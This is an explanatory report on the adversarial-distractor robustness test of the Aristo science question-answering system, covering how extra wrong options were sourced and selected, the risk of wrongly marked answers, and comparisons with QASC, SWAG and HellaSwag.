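# Adding wrong answers chosen to fool the solver: a robustness test for science question-answering systems, and what a small drop in score shows

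## The science exams, the solver and the idea of the test

Aristo is a computer program that answers multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle started work on it in 2014 and announced in 2019 that it had scored above 90% on the eighth-grade questions it attempted. A high score doesn't show whether the program has learned the science or only enough to tell the right answer from the particular three wrong ones the examiners chose. To find out more, the institute's researchers added four wrong options that the program rated highly to each four-option question and measured how far its score fell.

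In this report, a solver is a program that picks one option in a multiple-choice question, and a distractor is a wrong option. A question with four options is a 4-way question, and adding four more distractors makes it an 8-way question. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 12.5% with eight.

### The exams and the questions

New York State sets science exams for Grades 4, 8 and 12, the ends of elementary, middle and high school. Aristo's developers call all of them Regents exams. The New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Test, Science* (2005) has 45 multiple-choice questions and 35 that call for an answer in the pupil's own hand, with two hours for everything. Question 9 is typical of the shorter ones:

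> Which equipment will best separate a mixture of iron filings and black pepper?

The options are a magnet, filter paper, a triple-beam balance and a voltmeter. A pupil who knows that magnets attract iron but not pepper can pick the magnet. A pupil who doesn't know this can still rule out the balance and the voltmeter, which only measure things, and guess between the other two. How much this kind of elimination helps depends on the distractors.

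Aristo attempted only part of each exam. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, left out all questions that depend on a diagram, because they were interested in language and reasoning. They also left out all questions that ask for a written answer, which often require explanation and synthesis. Few of these would have remained anyway, since only 38 of the 482 written-answer questions from 13 years of Grade 8 exams have no diagram. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the Grade 8 exam remains, and Aristo's Grade 8 score covers only that quarter. In the 2005 exam, for example, 21 of the 80 questions are multiple choice and have no picture, map, graph or table.

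The Regents exams alone supply too few questions for a large test. Most of the material comes from ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) presented in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* It contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions without diagrams, written for pupils in Grades 3 to 9. Of these, 525 come from the New York exams, and more than 5,000 from a content provider that the institute does not name. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, includes the question about iron filings. (The initials also belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, an unrelated test of abstract reasoning that figures in papers such as *PotARCin* (2026).)

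ARC divides its questions into two sets, based on how two simple solvers answered them. One solver searches a huge collection of web text for a sentence that contains both the question and an option. The other measures how often the words of the question and the words of an option appear near each other. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong form the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 form the Easy Set. The question about iron filings and pepper is in the Easy Set, so at least one solver chose the magnet. A question is therefore in the Challenge Set because particular programs failed on it, and the test with added distractors applies the same idea to options by choosing wrong answers that fool the solver.

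The whole collection, including the Grade 12 Regents questions, has 9,366 questions, and the researchers kept 4,180 of them for testing. All but 39 of the 9,366 have four options, so random guessing would score 25.02% on average across the collection.

### Aristo and its scores

Aristo consists of eight solvers and a final step that weighs their confidence in each option. Three of the solvers rely on text search and word statistics, and two of those were used to split ARC. Another three are designed to reason: one links facts into a small graph that connects the question to an option, one checks whether retrieved sentences imply an option, and one handles only questions about how a change in one quantity affects another. The last two, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, use language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text.

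Aristo's accuracy comes mostly from its language models. On the 119 Grade 8 test questions, the five older solvers with published scores got between 61% and 69%, while AristoBERT got 86.6% and AristoRoBERTa 88.2%. All eight solvers together got 91.6%, or 109 questions. On the 632 Grade 12 questions, the full system scored 83.5%, only about a point more than AristoRoBERTa alone. As recently as 2016, the best system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam. Clark and colleagues also ran Aristo on the Grade 8 exams from 2017 to 2019, which they had not used to develop it, and it scored 93.3%, so the 91.6% doesn't seem to be due to one lucky set of questions.

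Later models have surpassed these scores. On ARC, Aristo scored 87.0% on the Easy Set and 64.3% on the Challenge Set. When *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared 31 language models on 1,000 ARC questions, the best score was 98.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98.0%. A score of 98% on four-choice questions is open to the same doubt as one of 91.6%, since it too depends on the wrong answers the examiners chose.

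### How AristoRoBERTa picks an answer

The test with added distractors used AristoRoBERTa alone, so its workings matter more than those of the other seven solvers.

The solver descends from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*. Such a model is trained in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, some of the words in billions of words of ordinary text are hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the words on either side. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one particular task, such as exam questions with their answers. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's internal numbers but takes far less computation than pre-training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT's training had stopped far too early, and they released a stronger model of the same type. Aristo's developers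 fine-tuned that model first on 87,866 questions from English reading exams in Chinese schools and then on just under 9,000 science questions.

The fine-tuned solver answers a question as follows.

1. A search engine finds up to ten sentences that may help. Normally the search query consists of the question and one option. For the test with added distractors the researchers searched with the question alone, to save computing.
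2. The solver joins these sentences, the question and one option into a single piece of text.
3. The model processes that text and outputs one number, the option's score.
4. The solver repeats this for every other option.
5. It picks the option with the highest score.

The score for an option *aᵢ* is *sᵢ = f(Kᵢ, q, aᵢ)*, where *f* is the fine-tuned model, *Kᵢ* the retrieved sentences and *q* the question. This is separate scoring, in which the model scores each option without receiving the others as input.

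The options meet only afterwards, in a step called normalisation, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The solver raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the options:

*pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

Normalisation divides every option's score by the same total, so it never changes the order of the options. In an example with invented scores, someone adds two distractors, a thermometer and an iron nail, to the question about iron filings.

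| Option | Score | Share with four options | Share with six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| magnet (correct) | 4.0 | 77% | 38% |
| filter paper | 2.5 | 17% | 9% |
| voltmeter | 1.0 | 4% | 2% |
| triple-beam balance | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| thermometer (added) | 1.5 | – | 3% |
| iron nail (added) | 4.2 | – | 47% |

The magnet's score stays at 4.0. Its share halves, but neither that nor the thermometer makes the solver choose wrongly. The solver now gets the question wrong only because the nail scores 4.2, perhaps owing to the word "iron" in the question.

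Once a solver's training has ended, an added distractor affects the result only if it outscores the correct answer, however many other options there are. Adding distractors cannot fix a question that the solver was already getting wrong, because the option that outscored the correct answer still does. Accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same, and the drop equals the share of all questions on which a new distractor outscores a correct answer that previously had the highest score. Further training removes this guarantee because it changes *f*, and with it every score. The options of a question do affect one another during training, which rewards the model for raising the correct option's share.

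None of this holds exactly for the complete Aristo system. Its final step uses normalised scores as well as raw ones, so the other options can affect how much confidence an option receives.

Separate scoring differs from the way people normally take exams, which is to read the question and all its options together before choosing. Most current language models also take such tests by joint reading. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks which of several animals has the greatest mass. Shown only the option "puppy", no one can say whether it is correct, because a puppy outweighs a lizard but not a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 21% of the Easy Set and 31% of the Challenge Set are hard to answer one option at a time. Showing all the options together raised the Challenge Set score of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, from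 64% to 93%. That comparison used general language models and the probability they assign to each option's wording, so a solver fine-tuned to score options, like AristoRoBERTa, may not lose as much. Still, on comparison questions it has to rely on something like a general sense of which animals are heavy.

In exchange, separate scoring gives stability. A model can come close to that stability even without a design like AristoRoBERTa's. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that when a model called Jev was asked a separate yes/no question about each option, the scores hardly changed as the list grew to as many as 128 options, even though all the questions were sent in one request.

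### The premise

Clark and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the test in their 2019 paper: if a system has mastery of the material, "we would expect its score to ...", meaning changes or additions to the wrong options. Mastery here means knowing the material well enough to answer correctly whichever wrong options come with the question. For example, someone who understands why a magnet works in this question will not switch to a nail, a trench or a joule just because it is also listed as an option.

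The same paper claims that Aristo's exam results show that modern language technology can master this task. A score of 91.6% supports that claim only for the wrong options that the examiners wrote. Under the premise, AristoRoBERTa must score the correct answer higher than any wrong option, including those that no examiner would have thought of.

"Relatively" is vague, though, and the paper doesn't put a number on it. If mastery keeps a score steady, a large drop is evidence against mastery. But a steady score isn't enough to show mastery, because it could have other causes, such as distractors too weak to tempt anyone. The researchers therefore looked for strong distractors.

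Adding four such distractors to each question lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. After further training on questions with added distractors, AristoRoBERTa still scored about 10 points lower on such questions than on the originals.

The September 2019 preprint gives the full method, including where the distractors came from and how the researchers ranked them, and the solver's score on each set of questions. A later magazine version of the article has only a short summary of the test.

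## Finding extra wrong answers and checking that they are wrong

Adding four distractors to each of the 4,180 test questions requires 16,720 wrong answers, far too many to write by hand. Researchers therefore collect a candidate pool of possible distractors for each question and add a few options from it. The options in a good pool are all wrong, but a solver without the relevant scientific knowledge might choose them. These requirements conflict because the most plausible wrong answers tend to be close to the right one, and an option that is close enough may also be right.

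### Frequent words from web searches

Some of Aristo's developers had already tried a test with words from web pages. Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, took 108 multiple-choice questions from New York's Grade 4 exams and replaced the three wrong options in each. They searched Bing for the text of each question, collected the text snippets of the top 2,000 results and split them into words. They discarded very common words such as "the" and any word in the question, then ranked the rest by frequency. The 30 most frequent words gave ten new sets of three wrong options, so 108 questions became 1,080.

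One of the original questions asks in which month New York State has its longest period of daylight, and the options are June, March, December and September. In a new version the options are "eastern", "June", "history" and "years". Anyone who notices the word "month" can answer that without knowing anything about the seasons. The three solvers in the experiment found the new questions harder than the old ones:

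| Solver | Original score | Score with web words | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 70.7% | 56.9% | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Word statistics | 73.6% | 49.2% | 24.4 | 33.2% |
| TableILP | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 | 12.3% |

The relative drop is the drop in points divided by the original score. The statistical solver had the largest relative drop, as expected, because the recipe looks for words that often appear near the question's words. TableILP, which links facts from a set of tables into a chain between question and option, had the smallest. Khashabi and colleagues took this as a sign of resilience, but they ran the experiment on questions they had also used to design TableILP's tables. TableILP scored 85.0% on those questions and only 61.5% on questions they had kept hidden, so its small drop may be partly due to testing it on questions used in its design.

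The experiment also replaces options, whereas Aristo's adds them. Replacing an option can help a solver by removing a wrong answer it had ranked above the right one, so each drop in the table is net of any such gains.

In a random sample of the new questions, whose size the researchers don't give, 3% had gained a second right answer. That is too few to explain even TableILP's drop of 10.5 points. Web words are easy to find and rarely correct, but mostly because they are irrelevant to the question. A solver that has only learned to look for a month when the question asks for a month will reject "eastern", so its steady score is little evidence that it knows the science.

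### Right answers to other questions

For the 2019 test, Clark and colleagues used the exams themselves as the supply. Every candidate was the correct answer to some other question.

People who invent wrong answers tend to leave patterns in them, such as favourite words, and a program can learn those patterns and pick the right answer without reading the question. This method avoids that problem by borrowing wrong answers from other questions, where they are the right answers, so they look like right answers here too.

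In *From Recognition to Cognition*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built a set of 290,000 questions about scenes from films. They used each correct answer once as the right option and exactly three times as a wrong one. Every answer is right in 25% of its appearances, so a solver gains nothing by memorising answers. They confirmed this with an answer-only test, in which the solver sees the options but not the question. A solver built on BERT scored 27.7%, barely above the chance level of 25%. With the question added, but still without the picture, it scored 53.9%.

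Aristo's 8-way questions have only part of this protection. Each has five options that are right answers to some question (the correct one and the four borrowed ones) and three that the examiners wrote as wrong answers. A solver that could perfectly recognise the look of a right answer but ignored the question would score 100% on the 4-way questions and 20% on the 8-way ones. However, the method has no quota like the one in the film questions, so the same answer can be a distractor in dozens of questions. A solver trained further on such questions could learn to reject that answer wherever it appears.

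For each question, Clark and colleagues formed a pool of about 100 borrowed answers, chosen by surface features such as length and punctuation. Without this step, a full sentence might appear among one-word options and be easy to spot as an addition. They also borrowed answers only from the same part of the same dataset, so test questions received answers from other test questions. Otherwise, right answers to test questions could have appeared in the training data labelled as wrong.

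An answer's length and punctuation don't indicate its meaning. One question in the 2019 preprint received the options "joule", "gradient", "trench" and "add heat", which are not all the same part of speech. If every exam counts as a separate dataset, each of the 119 Grade 8 test questions has just 118 borrowed answers, so a cut to 100 removes 18.

Borrowed answers can therefore be as easy to dismiss as web words. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, gives the example of a question about a European country for which none of the borrowed options was a place. Zellers and colleagues dealt with this by giving every pairing of a question *i* with a borrowed answer *j* a weight:

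*Wᵢⱼ = log Rᵢⱼ + λ log(1 − Sᵢⱼ)*

*R* is one model's estimate of how relevant the borrowed answer is to the question. *S* is another model's estimate of how similar it is to the question's own right answer. The first term favours relevant answers, and the second falls steeply as the borrowed answer approaches the right one in meaning. A matching algorithm then assigns answers to questions to maximise the total weight. The number λ sets the balance between the terms. Zellers and colleagues tested people on questions made with several values of λ and chose one at which people scored above 90%. Aristo's pool has no equivalent of the second term.

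### Options written by language models

A language model can write distractors for each question, which makes irrelevant options less likely. *From Understanding to Generation* used Llama 3.1 70B for this after borrowed answers caused problems.

The results look good for school science. Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, gave GPT-3.5 five similar questions as examples and had it write new distractors for ARC and several other question sets. Academics and doctors rated the options for 30 questions on a five-point scale. The model's options averaged 4.14 for relevance and 3.51 for difficulty, compared with 3.73 and 3.28 for the original ones. Thirty questions is a small sample, but generated distractors do seem to mislead other models. Some questions in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of nonverbal social reasoning, had one distractor written by an expert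 and two by a language model. When the tested models answered wrongly, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time and each of the generated ones about 39.0% of the time.

People are harder to tempt with AI-written wrong answers. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (2026), 47% of the AI-written distractors and 35% of the human-written ones each attracted fewer than 5% of examinees. *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* (2025) found that 68% of AI-written questions had at most one working distractor, compared with 36% of those written by human experts. A review, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (2026), found no significant difference in quality between distractors written by ChatGPT 4 and by people, but rated the certainty of this finding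 as very low. *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education* (2026) had experts rate questions by seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude-5. The median ratings were 4 or 5 for clarity but only 2 or 3 for the distractors.

For testing a solver, it matters more whether the options tempt programs. But generated options can bring back clues to the right answer that borrowed answers remove. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tried a strategy that ignores the question and always picks the option whose topic is most common in Wikipedia. On a set of four-option school science questions, it scored 34.0% with human-written distractors, 39.0% with distractors from the largest of three Qwen models, and 19.4% with distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, well below the 25% expected by chance. Topic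 frequency is a clue in both generated sets, because a solver trained on the GPT-OSS-120B set can learn to avoid the option with the most common topic. Generated options don't always contain such clues. *SciCustom* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on its generated science questions fell to 22%, close to chance, when the model could not see the scientific text behind them.

The most basic error is to offer the right answer as a distractor. In experiments by Alhazmi and colleagues, an older type of generator did this for about a third of ARC questions, while GPT-3.5 with examples did it for at most 0.2%. Zotos and colleagues had to repeat about 0.5% of their requests because the model had included the right answer, repeated a distractor or written the wrong number of distractors.

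A program can catch such errors by comparing words, but it can't so easily catch a right answer that is worded differently. For a question about the common term for H₂O, the language model Mistral generated "steam" and "ice" as wrong answers. Both are H₂O, so a strict marker might accept either. Alhazmi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable way to tell a good distractor from a valid answer.

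Asking a model for harder distractors makes it more likely that some of them are also correct. In *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) had models write easy and hard distractors for English exercises in which a word is missing from a passage. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each distractor fitted the gap at least as well as the official answer. When GPT-4o had also written the distractors, without examples, 6.8% of the easy ones and 16.9% of the hard ones were rated as fitting that well. With five worked examples, the figures fell to 1.6% and 6.8%. The rate was higher for hard distractors in all six methods compared.

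Kang and colleagues also tried an automatic filter. When they prepared training data for their own generator, they used the smaller model GPT-4o mini to check the candidates for valid answers in three passes, which removed 21.31% of them. GPT-4o still accepted 4.2% of the remaining hard distractors as valid, while five adult learners of English accepted only 1.6%. These percentages may not carry over to science, because the exercises test language, where several words often fit a gap, but harder distractors are probably more likely to be valid answers in science too.

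Human authors make mistakes too. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (2025), reviewers found factual errors in 6% of AI-written questions and 4% of human-written ones.

### When an added option is right

A wrongly marked option is an added option that is scored as wrong even though it answers the question correctly. Suppose one question asks which object conducts electricity, and the answer is a copper wire. Another asks what a magnet attracts, and the answer is an iron nail. If the nail is added to the first question as a wrong answer, that question has two right answers. A solver that picks the nail loses the point, so its score drops more than it should.

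Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) faced this problem when they built *QASC*, a set of 9,980 science questions with eight options each. They too borrowed right answers from other questions, but only from the 300 least similar to the one they were adding options to. They measured similarity by comparing the scientific facts behind the questions, because two questions about electrical conductors can have interchangeable answers even if they share no words. They then removed answers very different in length from the right answer and kept the 30 that a BERT solver rated highest.

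For the development and test questions, but not the training questions, three people marked every option they considered a valid answer. Khot and colleagues removed any distractor that received a vote, and dropped the whole question if more than four distractors received votes or the official answer received none. This eliminated 20% of the development and test questions. In the remaining questions, the lists shrank from 30 options, including the right one, to an average of 26.9 in the development set and 26.1 in the test set.

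If votes caused all of this shrinkage, the markers removed between three and four of every 29 distractors, or about 12%. Suppose each question gets four random candidates from another pool, in which 12% of the candidates are valid answers. The chance that all four are wrong is 0.88⁴, or about 60%, so about 40% of the questions would have at least one extra right answer.

The damage to the score depends on how a solver chooses between right answers. Take one that knows all the science and picks at random among the right options. With *k* wrongly marked options in a question, it gets the point with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Averaged over all questions, this gives the following losses:

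| Valid answers among the candidates | Questions with a second right answer | Points lost by the perfect solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| 3% | 11.5% | 5.8 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 9.5 |
| 12% | 40.0% | 21.3 |

If just over 5% of the added answers were actually correct, a solver with no gaps in its knowledge would lose 10 points, as much as Aristo lost after further training.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 12% figure applies to Aristo. The rule behind it is so strict that if each of three markers mistakenly ticks a wrong option only 3% of the time, together they will remove almost 9% of good distractors. The questions also differ. QASC has broad ones such as "What can trigger immune response?", which has many answers, whereas a question about which month has the longest period of daylight has only one. Valid answers tend to be concentrated in the vaguest questions, so the same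 number of them would spoil fewer questions than the table suggests. Votes may not explain all of the shrinkage either. No surviving question can have lost more than four distractors to votes, so an average loss of 3.9 in the test set would mean that nearly every question lost the maximum.

There are also reasons to expect a higher rate. Khot and colleagues avoided similar questions, but Aristo's pool had no such safeguard. The 12% also excludes the 20% of questions that Khot and colleagues threw out, which included the ones with the most valid answers.

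The researchers chose Aristo's distractors by adding the candidates that the solver rated highest, rather than drawing at random. If a pool of 100 candidates contains one valid answer, four random picks will include it 4% of the time. A solver that is accurate on science questions will rate it near the top, so this method will select it almost every time. The method therefore picks up right answers in the pool more reliably as the solver improves.

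Clark and colleagues do not report checking whether any of the added answers were actually correct. Some of the 10-point drop may therefore come from the solver choosing correct answers that were marked wrong, and their paper gives no way to estimate how much. The training questions may have had the same problem, in which case further training taught the solver to reject some correct answers.

### A procedure for checking

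Anyone repeating the test could borrow most of a check from QASC.

1. Remove candidates that repeat the right answer or differ from it only in wording. Avoid borrowing from questions that rest on the same fact.
2. Select the four distractors before anyone checks them. People then have to judge 16,720 options for Aristo's test questions instead of the 418,000 in the full pools, and they see the ones most likely to be right.
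3. Show three people who know the subject the question with all eight options in random order. Don't tell them which answer is official, and ask them to mark every option that is correct.
4. If they miss the official answer, set the question aside, because the question itself may be faulty.
5. Compare how often they mark the added distractors with how often they mark the examiners' original ones. The second rate shows roughly how many marks to expect from carelessness or from faults that the exam already had.
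6. Replace each added distractor that received a vote with the next candidate, and have people check the replacement too.
7. Calculate the drop both before and after the replacements, on the same questions. The difference is the part of the drop that came from the removed options.

If there is no money to check every question, a random sample will at least give an estimate of the share that have a second right answer. If none of 300 sampled questions has one, the true share is very likely below 1%.

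## Choosing the wrong answers that fool the solver

Each test question now has a pool of about 100 borrowed candidate answers. Clark and colleagues chose four from each pool by adversarial selection, which means choosing distractors because a particular solver rates them highly. They used AristoRoBERTa, the same solver they were testing, to rate the candidates.

### Taking the four highest-rated candidates

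The procedure for one question is short.

1. Search for up to ten helpful sentences, with the question alone as the query.
2. Have AristoRoBERTa score every candidate in the pool, just as it would score an exam option.
3. Rank the candidates by score.
4. Add the top four to the four original options.
5. Give the solver the resulting 8-way question.

No step requires a candidate to outscore the right answer, so all four may turn out to be harmless.

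One question asks for the name of "the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day". The original options are friction, light, force and weather, and the solver chose "weather". The top four candidates were "joule", "gradient", "trench" and "add heat". With these added, the solver chose "gradient".

If the same version of the solver answered both forms, "gradient" must have outscored "weather" and would have fooled the solver without the other three. The published example doesn't explain the high score, but texts about the atmosphere often mention temperature and pressure gradients, so a solver that relies on which words occur together could easily make this mistake. A pupil would probably reject "add heat" on grammar alone, and it is odd that a trench was among the four best of 100 candidates for a kind of air. Clark and colleagues remark that a person could easily rule out many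 of the added options. They give the example just after their results for the retrained solver, though, so the solver may have chosen "gradient" even after retraining.

Before retraining, adding the four distractors lowered accuracy by over 40 percentage points. Clark and colleagues give no exact figure and no breakdown by exam. The version of AristoRoBERTa in this test, a single model instead of the usual two combined, scored 69.1% on the original questions. If accuracy fell from that score, it ended below 30%, and the solver now missed more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

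Clark and colleagues call this drop in score unfair, because they had "by definition added choices that confuse the system". Even so, the way the solver works gives the drop a more definite meaning than they claim.

### Why the 8-way score is really a 104-way score

When the solver scores each option separately, its accuracy on the 8-way questions equals its accuracy on questions with all the candidates added, which have about 104 options each. The 2019 paper doesn't state this result, but it follows from the method.

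Let *s(a)* be the solver's score for option *a*, and let *c* be the correct answer. Let *O* be the three original distractors, *P* the pool of about 100 candidates, and *T* the four highest-scoring candidates in *P*. Assume there are no ties.

- The solver gets the 104-way question right exactly when *s(c)* is higher than the score of every option in *O* and *P*. Since *T* is part of *P*, it then gets the 8-way question right too.
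- Suppose instead that the solver gets the 8-way question right. Then *s(c)* is higher than every score in *O* and *T*. The highest-scoring candidate in the whole pool is in *T*, so *s(c)* is higher than every score in *P* as well, and the solver also gets the 104-way question right.

The solver therefore gets the same questions right in both versions. Picking the top four discards about 96 candidates, none of which could have changed the result.

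The proof holds only if each option has the same score during selection and during the test. The same model must score the options both times, with no training in between, and it must receive the same retrieved text. The slightly altered search helps keep the text the same, because searching with the question alone retrieves the same sentences for every option. If the pool contains wrongly marked options, the two scores are still equal, but both count some correct choices as errors.

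Adding only the top candidate would have lowered accuracy by exactly as much as adding four. The 12.5% chance level for an 8-way question is also the wrong comparison for this score. A solver that gave every option a random score would get 25% on the original questions but only about 1% on the adversarial ones, since the right answer would have to beat 103 others. The size of the pool matters more than the number of options shown. With 1,000 candidates per question, the test would still show eight options, but the solver would have to rank the right answer above ten times as many borrowed wrong answers.

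So the drop in score is an ordinary accuracy figure for going from four options to 104, and it is unfair only if someone reads it as the effect of going from four to eight. The test's premise still fully applies, because a solver that has mastered the subject should reject 100 wrong answers as reliably as four.

A solver's score can fall this far even if the solver is nearly always right about any single borrowed answer. With the original options, the solver got about 69 of every 100 test questions right. To keep all 69, it had to choose the right answer over every candidate in each question, which makes about 6,900 comparisons. If it got just 40 of these wrong, each in a different question, its score would fall by 40 points, even though it got 99.4% of the comparisons right. The score would fall by the same amount for a solver that got dozens of comparisons wrong in each of those 40 questions.

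Choosing the wrong answers at random would distinguish these two solvers. Every question that the solver newly got wrong has at least one candidate that outscores the right answer, and four random picks from 100 include a given candidate 4% of the time. Four random distractors would therefore have lowered the solver's score by at least 4% of the 40 points, or 1.6 points, and possibly far more. Clark and colleagues don't report this control, but some of the same researchers ran one for another set of science questions.

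### Selection by two models, with a random control

For QASC, Khot and colleagues used two BERT solvers to choose the distractors. Both had the same earlier training on English and science exams. The researchers then fine-tuned each on 8-way questions with a different random draw of added distractors, so that the two would make somewhat different mistakes.

The rule ranks distractors first by how many of the two models they fool, meaning how many score the distractor above the right answer. It breaks ties by subtracting the right answer's score from the distractor's in each model and adding the two differences, with the largest total ranked first. The scores are normalised, so a model with larger raw scores doesn't dominate the total.

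An invented example shows how the count takes priority:

| Option | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Models fooled | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right answer | 0.25 | 0.45 | – | – |
| distractor A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.35 |
| distractor B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.02 |

Distractor B scores within 0.01 of the right answer in both models, but A ranks higher because it fools one of them. With only one model, the rule would produce the same order as Aristo's, since the right answer's score is the same for every distractor in a question. Khot and colleagues also tried more than two models and noticed no change in the score of the solver they were testing.

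The chosen distractors can look as strange as Aristo's. For example, one question asks what seeps through rock and dissolves limestone to form caverns. The correct answer is carbon dioxide in groundwater, and the added options include "At the peak of a mountain" and something with a head, thorax and abdomen.

Khot and colleagues compared three versions of their development questions to separate the effect of choosing wrong answers that fool the solver from that of simply adding more options. They also compared two ways of finding helpful sentences. The better one searches twice, using new words from the first results to find a second fact.

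| Version of the questions | Accuracy with one search | Accuracy with two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Eight options, extra ones random | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| Eight options, extra ones adversarial | 61.7% | 72.9% |

Random distractors lowered the score by just over 3 points in both columns, while adversarial ones lowered it by 16.5 and 13.5 points. So about four-fifths of the drop came from choosing the distractors well, and a fifth from having more of them. Truly random distractors might have lowered the score even less, because the random ones used here came from a list of about 30 that a BERT solver had already picked as the most tempting.

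The rows may not cover the same questions. The four-option set had 825 development questions and the final 8-way set had 926. Some of the difference comes from questions that Khot and colleagues had rejected because people found more than one valid answer, then brought back with seven new distractors each. With about 900 questions, sampling error alone can shift a score by a point or two, so the 3-point effect of random options is uncertain. The 10-to-13-point gap between random and adversarial options is too large to be sampling error, though the recovered questions could account for part of it.

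These falls also can't be compared with Aristo's fall of over 40 points, because Khot and colleagues fine-tuned the solver on QASC questions before testing it, while Aristo's fall came before any such training. The 104-option argument doesn't apply to QASC either, because the models that chose the distractors were not the ones tested.

### Filtering in many rounds

Both methods choose the distractors once. An alternative that takes more computation is to choose them, train a new model on the result, replace the distractors that no longer fool it, and repeat. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method and called it adversarial filtering. Each of its 113,000 questions describes a moment in a video and asks what happens next. The right answer is the real next caption, and a language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each question.

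1. Assign nine of the 1,023 wrong endings to each question.
2. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for checking.
3. Train a filter, which is a model that tries to tell real endings from machine-written ones, on the 80%.
4. In each question of the 20%, find the wrong endings that the filter scores below the real one. Swap two of them for unused endings with higher scores.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new split, and stop when the filter's accuracy no longer falls.

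Zellers and colleagues wanted to remove stylistic clues, so their filters looked only at style, such as sentence length and common words. They used only the simplest filter for the first 100 rounds to save computation. The accuracy of the filters fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

Using a new split in each round makes it harder for a solver to recover its score through further training. Each filter trains on questions that already contain distractors from earlier rounds, so it can learn to recognize them. An ending survives only if it keeps fooling filters that have trained on similar endings. Aristo's distractors had to fool only one fixed solver, so Aristo could recover much of its lost score through further training.

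BERT soon scored over 86% on questions with the surviving endings, close to the human score of 88%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, fine-tuning the original pre-trained model again in each round. With the endings written for the first dataset, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many rounds they ran. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%, so the filter's success depended on the endings it had to choose from.

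On the final 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and the best model scored 47.3%. Making the questions easy for people but hard for models took human checking as well as filtering. On the questions from video captions, people initially scored 60% and BERT 25.5%. Zellers and colleagues then had people rate the endings, replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic, and kept the 25,000 questions with the most agreement. On those, people scored 94.0% and BERT-Large 51.7%. Much of the original difficulty seems to have come from endings marked wrong that were actually good answers.

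Khot and colleagues avoided the repeated rounds because retraining a large model each time can take an impractical amount of computation. Aristo's selection takes even less computation than their method because it trains no model and scores each candidate only once.

### Is the test unfair to the model that chose the distractors?

Suppose a second solver that also scores each answer separately takes Aristo's 8-way test, without any training on it. The test includes only four of the 100 candidates, the ones that AristoRoBERTa scored highest. A candidate that would have fooled the second solver may be among the 96 left out, so that solver's 8-way score is at least as high as its 104-way score, while AristoRoBERTa's two scores are equal. The second solver could therefore score higher than AristoRoBERTa on the 8-way test even if it would score lower on the full pool.

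In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much this kind of bias matters by removing questions instead of adding options. They used each of 18 language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to filter the test questions of four datasets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, then deleted the questions that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set, using versions fine-tuned separately from those used for filtering.

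Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. A pre-trained model usually dropped several places in the ranking when it was tested on questions it had filtered, and it never rose. Rankings on the hardest sets were unstable because the scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's place. But instability alone should move models up as often as down, so it doesn't explain why no model rose after its own filtering. The filters also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, which again suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the answer key.

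The HellaSwag results are consistent with this. BERT-Large was used to choose the wrong endings and still had the highest score of all the models tested, ahead of GPT at 41.7% and the smaller BERT-Base at 40.5%, but a strong model can lose more than its rivals and still score highest. Zellers and colleagues concluded that endings chosen to fool BERT had become hard for every other model as well. The result shows that distractors chosen with one model can also fool others, but it does not show how much larger BERT-Large's lead would have been with another filter.

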